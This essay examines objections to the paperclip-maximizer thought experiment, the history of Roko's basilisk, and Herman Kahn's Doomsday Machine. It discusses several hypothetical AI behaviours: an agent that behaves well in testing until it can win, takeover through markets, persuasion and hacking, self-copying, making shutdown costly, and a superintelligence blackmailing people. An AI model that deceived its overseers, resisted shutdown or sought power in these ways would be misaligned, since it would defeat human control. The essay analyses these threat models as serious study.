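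The usual reply is that the machine understands what people meant. Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), titled an essay on the point *The genie knows but doesn't care*. MIRI's researchers compared the machine to human beings in a passage that Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. They noted that people have learned natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but did not then decide that contraceptives were abhorrent.

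Pinker himself draws this distinction earlier in the same extract, where he objects to people who expect clever machines to crave domination: "being smart is not the same as wanting something". That is very close to the orthogonality thesis. By the same reasoning, the paperclip machine could be intelligent enough to work out what its makers had in mind without having the goal of doing it. Skill at balancing conflicting goals would not help either, because the machine has only one goal.

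Pinker's objection does work against the version in which somebody gives the machine an order and it takes the order too literally. Most newspapers told that version, and Pinker may have found it there. According to *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter on existential threats*, he ignored the scholarly literature and often relied on articles in outlets such as Reason, Salon and Wired.

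The point about testing is the stronger of the two. An agent that behaves well until it can win would pass its tests, as in the factory arithmetic, so passing proves little. But that agent plans perfectly and has no predecessors. Real developers would build many weaker systems first, and some of those would presumably act too early and reveal themselves. How reassuring this is depends on whether the developers would then change course.

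Pinker was confident that people would manage AI's risks. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", but simply about building bridges. A critic complained that Pinker had listed Russell among the unworried, although Russell does worry about badly designed AI. In Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker answered that Russell had also given five ways in which people would manage the risks, and took these as reasons why the fears were ill-conceived. But bridges stay up because engineers studied how they fall, and managing a danger by taking it seriously is no evidence that people were wrong to take it seriously.

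### Have language models made the example out of date?

In 2018 Pinker was talking about machines that did not exist, but within a few years language models could tell what people meant, at least in conversation. Matthew Barnett, a contributor to LessWrong, argued in 2023 that this should have made people at MIRI more hopeful.

Barnett agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand human values. But they had described a second problem, value identification, as hard. It meant producing a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones in a form that people could inspect and put into a machine. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron. He called the story "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading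 model in 2023, gave reasonable answers to moral questions in plain text that anyone could read. It also generally did what its user intended, even when that differed from the literal instruction. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron.

Yudkowsky answered that, since 1996, he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. He said the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, and that human wishes are so complicated that there is a lot to get in. One participant remarked that a program could dial a random number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody thinks telephones solved any part of the problem. Another objected that a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes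 the decisions.

Bensinger wanted concrete ways in which good language processing would help people control a superintelligence. Somebody suggested making the system reason in text so that a person could read along. MIRI's side allowed that such ideas might be useful, but denied that they solved a major part of the problem. Barnett also quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's who conceded that the two of them had not predicted that AI would handle language so well so early, before it could match humans in general science.

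When a system already exists, the reply that it may know what people want without caring about it needs evidence. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. Another participant, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but saw it as an open question whether powerful ones would do so robustly, without competing aims and under far heavier pressure to get results. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its successors' behavior on long tasks is better evidence on this than anything written in 2008.

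The two sides also meant different things by human values. Some of Barnett's critics meant what people would want after ideal reflection, which no chatbot can report. But Yudkowsky has set a much lower standard, writing that "please don't disassemble literally everyone" was already more than people were on course to get. A machine with an ordinary person's judgement would meet that standard, provided that it acted on that judgement.

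Barnett's argument weakens Bostrom's version of the example, the outer alignment failure. A well-meaning team that wanted an AI to run a factory today could explain the job in English instead of writing a formula that counts clips, and the system would understand that the planet was off limits. This is close to the remedy Bostrom suggested in 2003. The argument does not weaken Yudkowsky's version, the inner alignment failure, because Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 solved the problem of getting an AI to care.

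### Does intelligence bring power?

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, accepts the machine's goal but disputes its power to carry it out. In *How would AI kill all humans?*, a commentary published by CNA in September 2026, he ranked the paperclip scenario the second least probable of five. He described the example accurately, as "the perfect execution of improperly specified objectives" by a machine that doesn't hate anyone, but objected that it "confuses intelligence with power". He argued that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission, and that interest groups would go to court and environmental activists would block the bulldozers. He compared this to the opposition data centres already face.

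A serious objection to the example is that even very intelligent people often fail to get their way because others refuse to cooperate. Pinker argued that an AI without human help would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who pointed out that an AI that designs a faster chip still has to get it manufactured, in plants that need enormous amounts of energy and materials from all over the world. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker added that prophets of technological doom overlook the norms and institutions through which societies control their machines. The paperclip example leaves out how the machine would overcome these obstacles, so Frank Lantz invented the HypnoDrones to make the takeover happen in his game.

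*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) answers these objections in detail. It restates three arguments from the popular media as numbered premises and conclusions so that each step can be tested. One of them, which it calls the checkpoints argument, is that humanity would pass several points at which it could stop a dangerous AI. People could decline to build it, refuse it resources or weapons, stop short of automating the whole economy, or switch it off. Pinker had put it more briefly, saying that the way to deal with a malevolent and tamper-proof doomsday computer is not to build one.

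Swoboda and colleagues think that relying on any checkpoint after the first means underestimating a superintelligence, which by definition far outperforms people at planning and persuasion as well as mathematics. They expect it could make money on the financial markets, shape public opinion, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. It might also build itself into power grids so thoroughly that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

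This answer depends heavily on how "superintelligence" is defined. If the word already includes being far better than people at getting power, the machine gets power by definition. Walsh can still ask whether any amount of thinking would make something that good at persuading a judge who has decided to say no. In one version of the argument, which Swoboda and colleagues take from Blake Richards and three co-authors, the machine has a reason to protect people because it would depend on them for electricity and chips, much as humans depend on plants for oxygen. That reason lasts only until other machines can do the work, and a patient agent would plan for that.

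In the factory arithmetic, friction from planning law and activists would make a takeover much less likely to succeed. It would not make the machine safer to have around, because the linear agent would keep the same goal and either accept tiny odds or wait for better ones. The friction would still be a substantial gain, since a failed attempt would warn everyone. Data centres are an awkward example for Walsh, because companies have built a great many of them despite objections, with permission, by offering money and jobs.

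Swoboda and colleagues found the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and can agree not to. They doubted that people could do either, and noted that no leading laboratory had joined the six-month pause called for in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. That evidence has weakened a little, because by September 2026 Walsh was reporting "lots of talk about slowing down AI research" after Coxon's resignation.

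The other two arguments they examined do not depend on the paperclip example. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. They found no evidence that such talk had caused the boom in investment, since the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and they cited signs that interest in present harms had held steady or grown. The second is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human weaknesses such as carelessness and malice, so it is enough to work on those. They replied that if every bad outcome is counted as the result of someone's weakness, the claim is true of any technology and therefore empty.

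They concluded that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to discount existential risk. That conclusion leaves open how large the risk is. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

### Would the machine dare to improve itself?

Walsh thinks the world would withhold power from the machine, but Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumed the machine would have to buy it and reached a stranger result. The example had bothered him as an economist. In Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), he wrote that economists know how hard it is to align one party's incentives with those of another who acts on its behalf. If the argument was right, it was only a matter of time before "a random engineer" switched on the wrong AI.

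In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) borrowed a model of a "jungle" economy from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Everyone in it has a strength ranked between 0 and 1 and can take everything from anyone weaker. A newly activated paperclip AI starts at 0 and can spend resources to become stronger. It keeps doing so as long as the next person up the ranking owns more than the AI must spend to gain the extra strength.

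For example, suppose the world's resources add up to 1 and everybody holds an equal share. If reaching strength *s* costs *s*²/4, each increase in strength costs at most half of what it gains, so the AI goes all the way to strength 1, takes everything and has three-quarters left after the cost. If the cost is *s*², the AI stops at strength one-half, because going further would cost more than it gained. It takes half the world's resources, spends a quarter of the total on strength and keeps the other quarter, while the stronger half of humanity keeps what it had. The courts and activists in Walsh's commentary would correspond to a steeper cost curve in this model.

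Gans then added two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI faces the same problem as the people who built it. A power-seeking assistant would soon become stronger than its employer, take its resources and use them to gain more power. The paperclip AI would end up with no clips, which is worse than staying in the factory. It therefore switches on assistants that do research but never one that gathers power. It gets all its resources through voluntary trade, and nobody is worse off because it exists. Gans (2018) wrote for a wider audience in *AI and the paperclip problem* that "Our control problem is the AI's control problem too." He thought the greater danger was a human who deliberately built an AI to acquire power.

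Gans accepts the example's premise that people cannot control a superintelligence and shows that, if so, one superintelligence may be unable to control another. His result depends on the assumption that an AI cannot simply improve itself and keep its goal. He concedes that if it can "just do it", or can solve the control problem with perfect confidence, Bostrom's ending might come true.

An agent that values paperclips linearly, however, would not need perfect confidence to build a successor. In a comment on LessWrong's repost of the column, *AI and the paperclip problem*, one reader observed that the AI would gamble on a successor even if it thought success unlikely, because the prize is so vast. Suppose it gives the successor a one-in-a-million chance of still wanting paperclips, and a successor that does want them a one-in-a-million chance of taking the planet. The gamble then has a one-in-a-trillion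 chance of success, but its expected output is still two thousand times the factory's. With the same odds of taking the planet, Gans's AI would stay in its factory only if the chance of preserving its goal fell below about one in two billion. An agent that values clips by their logarithm is far more cautious. It would want a 44 per cent chance of success for the whole gamble, so Gans's conclusion easily holds for it.

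The same reader thought the AI could copy the code that describes its goal into the successor, which should be much easier than turning human morality into code. Another commenter answered that the AI could have such code without having it in a module that can be unplugged and reused. This objection matters most for Yudkowsky's version of the example, since a machine that acquired its goal through training may have no separate code to copy. Such a machine could still copy itself whole. Several identical machines that all want as many paperclips as possible have nothing to fight about, and together they would be stronger than one. Gans's model leaves this out because its agents cannot form coalitions.

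His argument does show that self-improvement, which many accounts of the paperclip machine take for granted, would be dangerous for the machine too. A cautious machine might put it off for a long time.

### Do thought experiments show anything about machines?

In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 7 October 2026), the writer Erik J. Larson considers the thought experiment as a whole rather than its individual premises. The essay argues that thought experiments like Bostrom's reveal less about AI than about "our own intuitions and fears". Larson sets the paperclips alongside famous earlier examples. In 1714 the philosopher Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, in which a visitor would find only parts pushing against other parts, and nothing to explain a perception. Einstein recalled wondering at sixteen what the world would look like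 to someone running alongside a beam of light. Newton said that a falling apple had made him ask whether the same force held the Moon.

Critics have had little time to answer Larson, but one possible reply is that his examples work in different ways. Leibniz's mill depends on the visitor feeling sure that there is no mind among the machinery, and, as Larson says, anyone is free to reject the conclusion. Einstein's question gradually led to the theory of special relativity, which physicists could test. The paperclip maximizer's conclusion follows from stated assumptions rather than a feeling, and it goes against most people's intuition, since they expect a brilliant mind to have sensible aims. Bostrom introduced it as an argument against anthropomorphism, and one coherent counterexample, however silly, is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence would have to be decent.

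Larson has a stronger case if the question is how likely the disaster is. Pinker has complained that people dream up disasters in a "probability-free zone", and the paperclip example does lack a probability. *Superintelligence* (2016), an Idle Words talk critical of Bostrom's argument, opens with a case in which people could supply one. In 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, someone asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. The idea sounds as outlandish as the paperclips, but physicists at Los Alamos checked it and calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody knows comparable laws for the goals a machine will acquire in training, so nobody can yet do the same calculation for an AI.

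## What did Roko's basilisk claim, and how did it become famous?

In July 2010, a LessWrong user writing as Roko published the argument now called Roko's basilisk. A few months later he wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas behind it, and put the odds of the harm he feared at about one in 500. Bostrom meant the paperclip disaster only as an illustration, and nobody has put a convincing probability on it, but Roko thought his punishing machine might really come to exist.

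### The argument of July 2010

According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an unfriendly article on a debunking site, Roko was then an intern at the Singularity Institute and a respected contributor to LessWrong. On 22 July, he wrote about donors who gave so much to the institute that their partners threatened to leave them. In a post the next day, he proposed a way out for such donors and gave the basilisk as a reason they might need one. They could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to donating any winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky accepts, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so some version of the donor would win and pay. When a reader asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

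The machine in Roko's argument is benevolent. Yudkowsky had proposed that a safe superintelligence should pursue what he called coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. A machine with that goal would wish it had existed sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, so if the machine could have saved them, each week of delay led to about a million preventable deaths. Donations might have shortened the delay, which gives the machine a motive to influence donors who lived before it existed.

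Roko suggested that the AI might do this with a threat, having committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about the danger of human extinction but did not give all their disposable income to preventing it. People who ignored the subject would enjoy "a world of fun and plenty", since a threat cannot influence anyone who does not foresee it. The most likely victims would be people who had thought about the threat, and some commenters complained that Roko had put them in danger by telling them about it.

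If a victim had died before the machine existed, the machine could work out what the person had been like, run a simulated copy of their mind and make the copy suffer. This works as a threat only against people who believe, as Yudkowsky does, that a good enough copy of them would be them.

To explain how a machine that does not exist yet could threaten anybody, Roko used decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. LessWrong's later article *Roko's basilisk* illustrates the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, he gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard account, each player treats the other's move as fixed and betrays, because betrayal pays more whatever that move is. But if a player faces an exact copy of himself, both will make the same move, so they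 can only get $10 each or $1 each. A player who follows causal decision theory still betrays and gets $1.

Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory. An agent that follows it takes into account that its choice and its copy's choice will match, although neither causes the other. Two such agents can cooperate even if they live centuries apart, provided each knows the other's reasoning well enough.

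Roko noticed that the same link could be used to make a threat. In LessWrong's example, Alice lives now and Bob is a program that will run later. Alice has read Bob's code, so she knows that he will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. If she is certain that Bob will exist one day, she has a reason to pay, even though he has never contacted her. LessWrong's users call such dealings "acausal" because neither side affects the other in the ordinary way.

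Roko concluded that nobody should build a machine like this. He called the punishment the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian", and he wanted to replace Yudkowsky's proposed goal with one that could not threaten the people working to prevent extinction. Most later versions of the story leave this out.

### Where it breaks

By the time the machine exists, each potential donor has either paid or not, so torturing those who didn't would use up resources without bringing the machine into existence any earlier. Commenters on LessWrong raised this objection immediately, and it defeats the argument under causal decision theory. It is not enough under Yudkowsky's theory, which was designed to let agents act on links that are not causal. Yudkowsky conceded this on Reddit in 2014, noting that most theories that allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also weaken the obvious objection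 to the basilisk.

Yudkowsky thought another obstacle was much harder to overcome. The machine would do best if people believed its threat and it never used resources to carry it out. Alice can rule out a bluff because she has read Bob's code, but nobody can read the code of a machine that nobody has designed. A donor alive today will therefore make the same guess about the machine whether or not it eventually punishes anyone, so it gains nothing by punishing. He wrote that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried.

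Even if people could see the machine's policy, they could still refuse to give in. Suppose a frightened donor's money is worth 100 units to the machine and punishing a donor who refuses uses up 1 unit. If the donor gives in with probability *p*, the threat earns the machine 100*p* − (1 − *p*) units on average, which is more than zero only if *p* is above 1 in 101. The machine can only lose by threatening someone who never gives in, so if it can predict this, it has no reason to make the threat. But a donor who refuses nine times out of ten is still worth threatening, because punishment uses up so little.

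Yudkowsky has recommended a similar calculation for bargaining. If somebody demands $6 when $5 would be fair, he would agree with a probability slightly below five-sixths, so that the greedy demand earns no more on average than the fair one. Although Roko was looking for a way to pay, he partly saw this point. He wrote that anyone who gave more out of fear would only make the machine more likely to want to punish them, which implies that donors who do not respond to fear are safer.

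The advice to refuse blackmail rests on an unfinished theory. According to LessWrong's article, nobody has produced a complete decision theory that provably resists blackmail, and nobody has proved that Yudkowsky's would give in to it. His 120-page paper on the theory postpones the formal algorithm. But the threat depends on the same unfinished theory, so anyone who doubts the theory has even less reason to give in.

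The argument also needs many things to be true at once. RationalWiki lists about a dozen, including that the machine could reconstruct a dead person accurately and that it would have no better use for the computing power. If twelve independent conditions each had an even chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 1 in 4,096. Several are much less likely than that. Someone willing to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous punishments may still feel afraid, as people have since the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to bet on God because the possible reward is infinite and the possible loss is small.

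The usual reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe only for gain. Yudkowsky made the same point in the original discussion, saying that an opposing AI was as reasonable to imagine as Roko's. Roko accepted the comparison with Pascal in 2020. RationalWiki's example of an opposing AI is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which blames humanity for its own suffering and torments the last five people alive. Anyone who expected AM would do better to try to stop AI research than to fund it.

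This reply is weaker than it looks, because the opposite threats may not balance exactly. Almost any goal is easier for a machine to achieve if it exists sooner, so machines that would punish people for not helping may be somewhat more likely than machines that would punish them for helping. However, machines with different goals would each demand the donor's entire disposable income, and the donor could give it to only one of them. The strongest objection to the basilisk concerns the machine's motive, since a machine that gains nothing by punishing people is no threat, however likely it is to exist.

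### The ban and its effects

In his first response, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and warned readers, partly in capital letters, not to think about superintelligences blackmailing them in enough detail to give the superintelligences a motive to do it. He also laid out a policy of accepting good acausal trades and ignoring all acausal blackmail. Roko had mentioned that the idea had given someone at the institute terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky cited this as one reason for banning the post.

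Within four hours he had deleted the post and all the discussion beneath it. In a notice left in their place, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would justify deletion even if everything in the post was false, "which is hopefully the case" (quoted in Beth Singler's 2016 conference abstract, *Don't read this post*).

In 2014 Yudkowsky said he had never believed Roko's version. He was shocked that Roko, who thought the idea would get its readers tortured, had posted it on the public internet. He also feared that some variant might survive the obvious objections. Since nobody would benefit from reading about the idea, he saw no reason to keep the post up. He was treating it as an information hazard, meaning information that is risky to spread.

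His readers in 2010 could not have been expected to work this out. He had written that a person has to be really clever "to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", and that Roko might have given superintelligences a motive to do "extremely evil things". He later admitted that he should have made clear that he did not endorse the argument, and he called deleting the post "a huge mistake".

The deletion also removed many arguments against the basilisk, so people who were frightened by it lost the material most likely to calm them. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time the moderators deleted a post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation that would slightly raise the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky did not give in to this threat either.

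A commenter had noted that the post resembled "BLIT", a 1988 story by David Langford in which people paint mind-destroying images called basilisks on walls. For some months members called it "the Forbidden Post", and early in 2011 one of them called it "Roko's basilisk". By then the subject had reached RationalWiki, where an anonymous editor wrote a few months after the deletion that LessWrong was suppressing an idea too horrible to know, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." LessWrong's members could not discuss the matter on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source for several years. Distressed LessWrong readers began emailing its editors for help, and the editors added a section of advice.

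In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote about the idea in a Slate article headlined *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*. That November the webcomic xkcd mentioned it in a strip about the AI-box experiment, in which a person playing a confined AI tries to talk someone else into letting it out. In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one reader regretted that many people would first learn of the AI-box problem alongside an "extremely speculative idea" that the comic made easy to mock. Another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for Yudkowsky's institute. "Blasphemy," someone replied, "our mascot is a paperclip." LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, more than five years after Yudkowsky imposed it.

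In the same year, the Canadian musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in her video for "Flesh Without Blood". In 2018 Elon Musk thought of the same pun on Roko and the ornate eighteenth-century style, looked it up and found that she had already used it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes how he wrote to her on Twitter and the two then appeared at the Met Gala as a couple. By the time the idea reached celebrity news this way, it had changed a good deal. In The Conversation's version, people face an all-powerful machine that will make them obsolete if they help it and may punish them for eternity if they do not. This version leaves out the machine's benevolence and the recommendation not to build it. In an episode of the TV comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer works on an AI because he is afraid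 of what it will do to those who did not help.

In 2025 the New York Times reported on the Zizians, a small group on the edge of the LessWrong community that news reports have connected with several killings. According to the newspaper, Ziz LaSota, after whom the group is named, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. The article quoted a post on her blog in which she described coming to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, all the unfriendly AIs would band together and torture her for as long as the universe lasted.

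Roko's machine is friendly and punishes people who fail to help, whereas LaSota described unfriendly machines that punish people who do help. Opposite threats like these ought to cancel out, but LaSota appears to have been frightened anyway. Her blog post is evidence that such ideas can take hold of a person, but it does not show that the basilisk caused any of the violence. Anna Salamon, who directs an organisation that teaches reasoning skills to this community, gave the newspaper a broader explanation. She said that people who believe AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody are already part of the way to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

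### How many people believed it?

The best evidence comes from a survey of people who read LessWrong or had moved on to related sites. It ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and drew 3,083 respondents, according to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. The percentages below are of those who answered each question.

| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%) said yes, but that its conclusions do not apply for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |
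| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%) said yes, but only because they worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |

The figure of 75 believers is probably too high. In any poll a few per cent of people will agree to something absurd, by mistake or for fun, and the survey's organiser regretted not including a check question about whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus. Eight of the 75 had also said that they did not know what the basilisk was, and only about half thought that ideas of this kind are dangerous because of decision theory, as someone who accepted the argument and feared the machine should. On the other hand, some believers may have kept quiet to avoid ridicule, and the most frightened may have left the community long before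 2016.

Most of the worry was short-lived. Of the 804 people who had worried about the basilisk at all, 711 (88 per cent) had never done so for more than an hour at a stretch. The organiser's analysis gives 94 per cent because it includes people who had never worried. Eight people reported worrying for longer than a month, four of them for years. Those few could have been in real distress, as the emails to RationalWiki also suggest.

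The survey also bears on the suspicion that Yudkowsky's institute profited from the basilisk. People who believed in it were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute. Together, though, they had given $6,601, around 5 per cent of the total, which is about what one would expect from a group of that size. People who worry about AI in general are likely both to donate and to feel uneasy about the basilisk, so the higher donation rate does not necessarily mean that anybody gave out of fear of it.

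The answers also show that the ban had failed badly, since about as many people had first read the argument on RationalWiki (314) as in Roko's own post (323).

### Auerbach, Bensinger and Singler

Auerbach wrote that the basilisk threatened only people who had already accepted timeless decision theory and the other background assumptions, and that at least some LessWrong members had. He did not claim that it was likely to appear. He repeated a friend's remark that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism", and wrote that he worried less about the basilisk than about people who think they have "transcended conventional morality".

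Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute replied in 2015, after the ban had ended. He pointed out that Auerbach had not shown how many people believed the argument, and that commenters had rejected it from the start. He added that Roko had argued against building this kind of AI, because it would torture people if they built it, but journalists had turned this into advice to help the AI. He quoted a Business Insider article whose moral was that "you better help the robots". When a commenter in 2010 predicted that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's door, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob. Bensinger blamed much of the legend on LessWrong's moderation.

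The survey supports Bensinger's claim about belief, though his reply came first. It also partly supports Auerbach. Counting the qualified answers, 28 per cent of respondents thought Roko's reasoning was correct in some sense, but most of them denied that anything followed from it. A visitor to the site would therefore have met a fair number of people who took the reasoning seriously. Auerbach's worry about morality also has a basis in the original post, where Roko treated torture as something a well-meaning machine might choose because the expected benefits outweighed the harm. Yudkowsky rejected this. He put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people who had not helped it at about zero, and said that if he expected a design to do so he would build a different one.

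Singler, an anthropologist, was less interested in whether the argument works than in its resemblance to religion. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017) treats it as an example of implicit religion, a term for secular commitments that take a religious form. She found it significant because the community defines itself against religion and sets out to perfect human reason. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, she said it was interesting to see an "explicitly secular community" adopting religious ideas. Members noticed the likeness too. One respondent to the 2016 survey said the basilisk was a sort of "Rational Devil" to set against the superintelligent AI's "Rational Messiah", and found it silly and mildly off-putting.

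The religious reading fits the community's reaction very well, with its forbidden text and fear of punishment after death, but it fits Roko's post less well. Pascal wanted his readers to devote themselves to God, while Roko wanted his to stop anybody from building a godlike AI. The resemblance to religion also doesn't show that the community's other beliefs are false. People have pictured the end of the world in religious terms for thousands of years, so a forecast of a real catastrophe would remind them of those pictures too.

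### A reply to a different argument

Roko's machine has the goal its designers intended. It aims to save lives, and it singles out people who knew about it in advance. The paperclip maximizer is dangerous because its goal leaves people out, and it would kill everyone, including those who had never heard of it. The basilisk was therefore never a reason to fear misaligned AI, and finding it absurd is no evidence about whether an indifferent machine would be safe.

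Critics nevertheless use the basilisk against people who fear indifferent AI. Rhizome titled its review of the paperclip game "Bostrom's Basilisk", although the basilisk was not Bostrom's idea. The later blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* is more pointed. It discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about extinction through AI, calls belief in the basilisk "even more unhinged than it sounds", and notes that the belief comes from Yudkowsky's website. Yudkowsky did found the site, but he also deleted the original basilisk post and wrote several of the best-known objections to it.

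Albert Burneko made this move most fully in his Defector column *What If We Could Have A Future?* (9 September 2026). He opened with the basilisk and called it popular among the hyper-rationalists and tech-industry people who now control a large share of the world economy. Twitter posts by two Anthropic employees, who wrote that AI might kill everyone, had reminded him of it. One, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, and the other put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years.

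Burneko thinks the claim laughable when applied to current products, which he compares to autocorrect, but he objects mainly to the purpose of the warnings. Most of the people who make them go on building AI, and he concludes that they want the public to accept the technology as inevitable and ask only how to build it. He calls this "the basic trick of Roko's Basilisk", in which people imagine a fixed future, obey it in advance, and so give up the idea that they could collectively refuse. He considers the result regressive and fascist.

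Part of this is right. The popular version of the basilisk does assume that somebody will build the machine whatever anyone else decides, and Alice's reason to pay depends on her certainty that Bob will exist. People who warn about superintelligence have also long believed that it will come sooner or later, and in 2003 this was one of Bostrom's reasons for wanting it soon. It is also fair to ask why people who believe there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction keep working on its cause. The answer may reveal something about their sincerity or courage, but the size of the risk does not depend on either.

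The comparison does not fit the warnings themselves. Neither post, as Burneko quotes it, mentions a machine that punishes anyone. A person who obeys the basilisk builds AI out of fear of what it will do to those who held back. Coxon instead left his job at an AI company and warned the public about what AI might do to everyone. The talk of a slowdown that followed his resignation also suggests that not everyone thought the technology was unstoppable. Burneko's stronger evidence, which did not depend on the basilisk, was that most of the people issuing warnings stayed in their jobs.

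Burneko also seems not to have known how the original argument ended. He wants people to decide together not to permit a machine capable of such things. In the post that Yudkowsky deleted, Roko had reached nearly the same conclusion, though he objected to one design and not to AI as a whole.

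## Did earlier caricatures, the Doomsday Machine and grey goo, meet the same fate?

Roko argued that nobody should build his punishing machine, but journalists portrayed him as its advocate. Something similar had happened half a century earlier to Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* describes a machine that would destroy all human life if anyone attacked the United States, and explains why nobody should build it. Four years later a film made the machine famous, and some writers still think Kahn proposed building it.

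### Three machines that Kahn rejected

Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. Kahn begins by warning that he will discuss "idealized (almost caricaturized) devices", which he hopes will draw attention to the most ominous possibilities and clarify strategic thinking. Bostrom was just as plain 43 years later when he called his paper "a cartoonish sketch".

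The Doomsday Machine costs, say, $10 billion and has no function except to kill everyone. Its owners bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device, which destroys the Earth.

Kahn used the machine to test ideas about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to punish it. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) distinguished three kinds. Type I deters a direct attack on the United States. Type II uses the threat of a strategic strike to deter other extremely provocative acts, and Type III deters lesser aggression by making it unprofitable. Kahn wrote that the Doomsday Machine seemed "ideal" for Type I, apart from such things as coding errors, because any Soviet leader who ordered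 an attack would automatically kill himself and his whole population.

Kahn then extended the idea to the other two types. The owners of a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" would feed its computer information about world affairs and write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing every forbidden act. If the computer detected a violation, it would blow up the world. The Soviets would naturally rush to build their own machine and publish a code for the Americans. Kahn observed that the two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine.

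Kahn's third device, the "Homicide Pact Machine", was closer to real policy. It would make each side destroy the other automatically if deterrence of a direct attack failed. It had many of the Doomsday Machine's drawbacks in a milder form, and its main advantage was that neither side would be killed by its own equipment. He thought it dangerous because it "no longer strikes some people as bizarre".

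That remark shows that Kahn meant the caricature as a criticism of "massive retaliation", Washington's official strategy in the 1950s of threatening an all-out nuclear strike in response to an attack or other serious provocation. Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005) explains that Kahn presented the automatic machine as the ideal deterrent for anyone who really believed in massive retaliation. He expected readers to recoil from the machine and then ask what was wrong with the policy it resembled. He told a group of officers in charge of the bombers that they had no war plans, only "wargasms", and he wanted the United States to have options for fighting a limited nuclear war.

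According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does very well on the first four, but coding errors might set it off by accident. Kahn rejected it as insufficiently controllable, since if deterrence failed it would kill too many people too automatically. Even if people controlled the trigger, he did not think any government would pay billions to give a few individuals that power over the world.

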